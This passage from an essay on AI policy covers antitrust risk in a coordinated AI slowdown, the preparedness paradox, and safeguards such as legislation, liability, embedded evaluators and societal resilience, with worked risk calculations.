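Competition law makes a joint slowdown harder. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

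Under American law, similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. But a real agreement to delay products would be legally risky even with good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that they couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

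The legal risk is greatest when rival companies promise each other to slow down. A company avoids this risk if it delays its own model without consulting anyone, or if a law makes every company wait.

### Why success looks like overreaction

If a precaution works, nothing happens, and people may conclude that it was unnecessary. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox. Jonas anticipated it when he wrote that it would be very unjust to mock alarmists after a disaster fails to occur, because their warnings might have prevented it.

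Suppose an AI danger would cause a disaster in 5% of years, and a rule prevents it completely. Ten years without a disaster would follow whether or not the danger was real, so they are not evidence either way. Even without the rule, a real danger of this size would have a 60% chance of causing no disaster in ten years.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) studied American spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in later damage.

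Some precautions really are excessive, though, and supporters can use the paradox to excuse any waste. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new year's date. Very little went wrong. Engineers had found and repaired many real faults, but countries that spent much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

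The comparison with the less prepared countries makes that judgement possible. Before a delay, an AI developer could record what it expects to find. Afterwards, it could publish what it found and how bad the consequences could have been. Amodei reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but nobody can tell how much harm this prevented without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

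### Safeguards that need less restraint

If a law required both teams in the model to do eight months of safety work, neither could win by doing less, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 20%. Amodei's proposed federal law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor, and a means of controlling the overall pace. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules. A legislature can repeal a law under the same pressure that makes a company drop its policy, but it has to do so slowly and in public, so a law is closer than a company policy to Elster's idea of binding.

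Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Amodei says AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. It would have a financial reason to take the risk for any profit above $10 billion. If the damage included human extinction, no court would be left to collect. Liability therefore suits harms that are common, provable and small enough to pay for, such as bad medical advice or a leaked database.

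Verification would have helped the Biological Weapons Convention, and it determines which limits on AI are worth agreeing to. Inspectors could probably detect a large training run from a data centre's chips and electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell from outside whether researchers were using a new model during its 14-day wait. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators, with access like that of employees, the key step, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

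The banking example also shows the method's limits. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. AI evaluators would need to report breaches to someone with the power to stop a training run. In the racing model, knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race worse, so evaluators should tell rivals whether a company is keeping the rules, but as little as possible about how far ahead it is.

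Resilience, here meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or failure, requires the least restraint from developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed at which AI's effects arrive to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. Resilience could include repairing old software, keeping hospitals running when their networks fail, and screening synthetic DNA orders before companies fill them.

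Better defences are especially useful against the unilateralist's curse. In an invented example, ten developers each have a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does. If a release has a 50% chance of leading to disaster, the overall risk is 20%. Halving each developer's error rate reduces the overall risk to 11%. Leaving the error rates unchanged but improving defences, so that a release has only a 10% chance of leading to disaster, reduces it to 4%. However, improving defences that much might cost far more than improving ten companies' judgement.

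Defences built for today's attacks may also fail against a system that is better than its opponents at finding weaknesses, and they do little about an AI that people have willingly put in charge. They also take years to build, and a hospital can't replace its computers in a six-week delay. A slowdown would therefore protect the public more if governments used it to finish such work and had listed the most urgent repairs before it began.
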